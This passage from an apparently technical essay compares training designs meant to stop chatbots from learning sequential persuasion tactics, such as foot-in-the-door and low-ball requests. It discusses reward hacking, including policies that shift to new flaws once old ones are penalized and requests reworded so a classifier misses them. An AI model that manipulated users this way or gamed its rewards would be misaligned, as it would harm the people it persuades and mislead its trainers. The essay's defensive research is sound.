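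This is strong evidence that rating with hindsight can discourage false claims, at least in this kind of task, but weaker evidence about sequential tactics. Participants chose from fixed questions and read prewritten answers, so the study tested the chatbot's claims but not whether it prepared people for a later request. The training ratings came from a language model.

In the two-turn example, some donors might regret giving after they see a simulated bank statement, and then rate the request as low as people who refused. With full credit for later ratings, the tactic loses its advantage once about 19% of donors do this. But donors who don't realize the petition influenced them may not regret giving. The formula also assumes preferences stay fixed, which may not hold if signing changes how people see themselves.

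Low-balls are also hard to catch by rating conversations afterwards, since people usually know the full price before they pay. In hindsight, they might still see a cheaper alternative. Liang and colleagues warn that simple simulations may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events, with rewards based on what later happened. A charity could wait to see how many donors cancel before rewarding its chatbot. That would take months, though, and the chatbot might learn to discourage people from canceling. In the MONA experiments, waiting for the outcome before assigning rewards also brought back multi-step reward hacking.

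### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues kept an ordinary reward model but added penalties for bad habits as these appeared. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and their scores, looking for flaws that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one penalty each time. A smaller model then checked every new reply against the current list. The reward was

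$$r_t(h,a) = r_{\text{RM}}(h,a) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} v_j(h,a)$$

where *r*_RM is the reward model's score, *B*ₜ is the current list and *v*ⱼ is 1 if the reply shows habit *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a deduction of that size turns an even choice between two replies into a 38% chance for the penalized one. The system dropped a penalty when no sampled reply triggered it.

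On a six-point test of counseling quality, the model averaged 3.39 late in training without penalties and 3.84 with them. Stopping early would have achieved much of the same gain, since the best checkpoint without penalties scored 3.69. The score for how natural and unformulaic the replies were improved most, from 2.52 to 3.66. The gaps were at least as large when two other models did the judging. But each kind of training was run only once, and language models also played the patients.

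Multi-turn training alone didn't stop the reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues had some reason to hope it would, because the reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it might give lower scores if every reply began with "Okay". With penalties added, quality stayed high.

They also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favored replies without the known flaws. The policy then exploited mostly different flaws. A fundraising chatbot that is no longer rewarded for asking people to sign a petition might likewise ask for a different small favor.

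None of the published penalties is for making a small request and then a larger one. The closest is probably a penalty for reassuring patients that an exercise won't be a burden before they have agreed to try it. The reassurance may make the exercise easier to accept, but it happens within one reply.

The instructions required that a judge be able to check each penalty on a single reply, with the conversation in view. Sequential tactics could still be penalized, since a judge could check whether a reply uses a signature as a reason to ask for money. Noticing the pattern is harder. The 32 replies came from 16 prompts, and a new penalty needed evidence from at least two prompts. If a tactic appears independently in 1% of replies, only about 4% of samples would contain enough evidence. At 10%, about 84% would. Such penalties can stop a tactic from spreading further, but the tactic will often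 go undetected while it is rare.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

A developer could also penalize a system's effect on people, without having to list the behaviors that cause it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Their recommender earned reward for three things:

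$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \; x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t \cdot \tilde{u}_t\right]$$

Each product estimates how much a user would enjoy the chosen item *x*ₜ. The first uses their current tastes *u*ₜ, the second uses their original tastes *u*₀, and the third uses *ũ*ₜ, the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. A recommender that changes people's tastes to make them easier to please scores high on the first product and low on the other two.

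| Far-sighted training | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three parts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Judged by their original tastes, users of the first recommender would have got nothing out of the items they were choosing. The second recommender's higher sum isn't surprising, because the researchers trained it on all three parts. The more useful result is that it lowered users' enjoyment, judged by their current tastes, by 30%. A recommender trained to look only one step ahead, without the extra terms, had a sum of 9.69, so the shorter horizon reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

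A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also learned a model of the users from logged choices. Training with this model still worked, with a sum of 15.52 on the true simulated users. But the model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum, giving 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. The researchers had also designed the users so that changing their tastes would benefit the recommender.

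Choosing a baseline for chatbots is difficult. Someone who reads about stray dogs may start to care about them without being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can count harmless changes against a system. It can also miss a tactic that doesn't change preferences. For example, people who give $20 because they feel they owe the chatbot something may not want to give any more than they did before.

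### Comparing each yes with an outright request

A more direct design would look at what people agree to. The chatbot would lose reward when someone accepts a request that comparable users refuse if it asks them outright, with the full terms. If *A* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and *q* is the share of comparable users who accept the outright request, the reward for making the request becomes

$$r' = r - c\,(A - q)$$

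where *c* sets the size of the deduction. An honest outright request loses nothing on average, because the deductions after a yes balance the refunds after a no.

In the two-turn example, people who accept rate the request 0.7 higher than people who refuse. If *c* is also 0.7, the request is worth 0.3 + 0.7*q* on average, regardless of what the chatbot did beforehand. With *q* at 22.2%, that is 0.455, so the petition gains nothing, just as it gained nothing when requests were scored on people's initial willingness. A *c* of just over 0.23 is enough to make the plain answer better over the whole conversation.

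The same rule covers door-in-the-face and the low-ball. For a low-ball, comparable users would hear "$22 a month, including the fee" from the start. For staged disclosure, they might hear that the company sells loans before the chatbot asks about their debts.

With *c* at 0.7, the chatbot earns 0.455 whether the person says yes or no. One drawback is that it then has no incentive to persuade anybody, even by truthfully explaining what the money pays for. The comparable users should therefore hear the same facts about the charity, so that only the preparation differs.

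The rule also penalizes sorting as if it were persuasion. In the earlier example where the petition changed nobody's mind, 35% of people would have donated anyway, but 52.5% of those who signed donated. The rule would deduct reward for the difference. Comparing donation rates among everyone who talked to the chatbot, including people it never asked for money, would fix this, because 35% donate with or without the petition. But if the developer deducted reward only when the overall rate exceeded *q*, the chatbot could use foot-in-the-door on 42% of people, leave the rest alone and keep the overall rate at 22.2%.

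### Testing the rule on step-by-step help

Suppose 5% of people would agree to get up at 6:30 every morning if asked outright, and 60% would agree after a week with the sleep coach. With *c* at 0.7, the coach loses 0.385 per request on average, while the charity chatbot loses 0.214. The rule therefore penalizes good coaching more than the tactic it was meant to stop.

The penalty works better, and fits the definition of a sequential tactic more closely, if comparable users hear the whole plan. The coach could tell them it will start with charging the phone outside the bedroom and build up to 6:30 mornings. If 55% accept that plan, the average deduction falls to 0.035. The charity would have to say, "We'd like you to sign a petition first, because that makes people more likely to give $20 a month," and few people would probably accept.

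The email assistant needs a slightly different comparison, because using it for 40 minutes helps people judge whether it is worth $8 a month. Comparable users could hear about the fee first and then get the same 40 minutes of help. If 45% of them pay, compared with 60% of people who hear about the fee at the end, the rule deducts only for the 15 percentage points that come from the late disclosure.

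The algebra tutor is still a problem, because a pupil who believes they can't do algebra may refuse any plan that mentions algebra, even though the puzzles would help. A developer could exempt tutoring, or ask people who have seen the whole sequence whether they would recommend it to a new pupil.

### What the comparison would cost

A company would have to ask about 415 people outright to estimate an acceptance rate of 22% to within 4 percentage points. Foot-in-the-door often adds only about 9 points, so the company might need an estimate within 2 points, which takes about 2,300 people if the true rate is 40%. It would need a separate estimate for each important request and type of user. The requests should be real, since people don't always do what they say they would. A popular chatbot has enough users for this, but the company would lose some sales among the people it asks outright.

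Simulated users would be much cheaper. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating conversations, calls realistic simulators indispensable for training and testing chatbots over many turns. But *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack what a simulator needs to reproduce their behavior. It proposes simulating the conversation, comparing the result with the real one and improving the description. Comparison with real conversations wouldn't fully test *q*, because someone who got the petition first never received the outright request.

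If a simulator estimates *q* at 45% when it is actually 22%, a request is worth 0.615, more than not asking. The chatbot wouldn't gain from the petition, but it would learn to ask everyone for money. Underestimating *q* would penalize honest requests.

The developer also has to choose the comparable users based on the information available before the chatbot's first preparatory move. Otherwise, the developer would compare people who signed with other people who signed and miss the tactic's effect. The chatbot might also avoid the deduction by making requests that a classifier doesn't recognize, such as "Most people who sign also give $20."

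### Which routes each design blocks

Developers could combine several of these designs, since they block different routes to a sequential tactic.

| Design | Routes it blocks or weakens | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting each reply only with its immediate rating | Credit from later ratings | Requests that raters like separately; scripts from human text; choosing versions by return visits |
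| MONA | Credit from later outcomes, even for tactics the overseer doesn't know about | Overseers who approve of the steps; scripts they don't mark down; choosing versions by return visits |
| Context swapping | Some of the advantage a version gains from its own earlier replies | Separately liked requests; scripts; settings where conversations differ too much to swap |
| Preferences between whole conversations | Separately liked requests and scripts, if the judge notices the sequence | Credit for the early move whenever the judge misses it |
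| Scores from simulated continuations | Early replies that lead to bad simulated outcomes | Tactics that raise the chosen score without visible harm |
| Hindsight ratings | Approval based on false expectations; early approval that people later regret | Tactics that people don't regret or don't recognize |
| Penalties written during training | Common habits from any source, once the system has described them | Rare sequences; new variants; choosing versions by return visits |
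| Preference-shift penalties | Rewards for making people easier to please | Tactics based on obligation; harm that a learned user model misses |
| Asked-outright comparison | Rewards for extra acceptances of a known request, whatever produced them | Unrecognized requests; wrong estimates of *q*; harm that doesn't involve a request |
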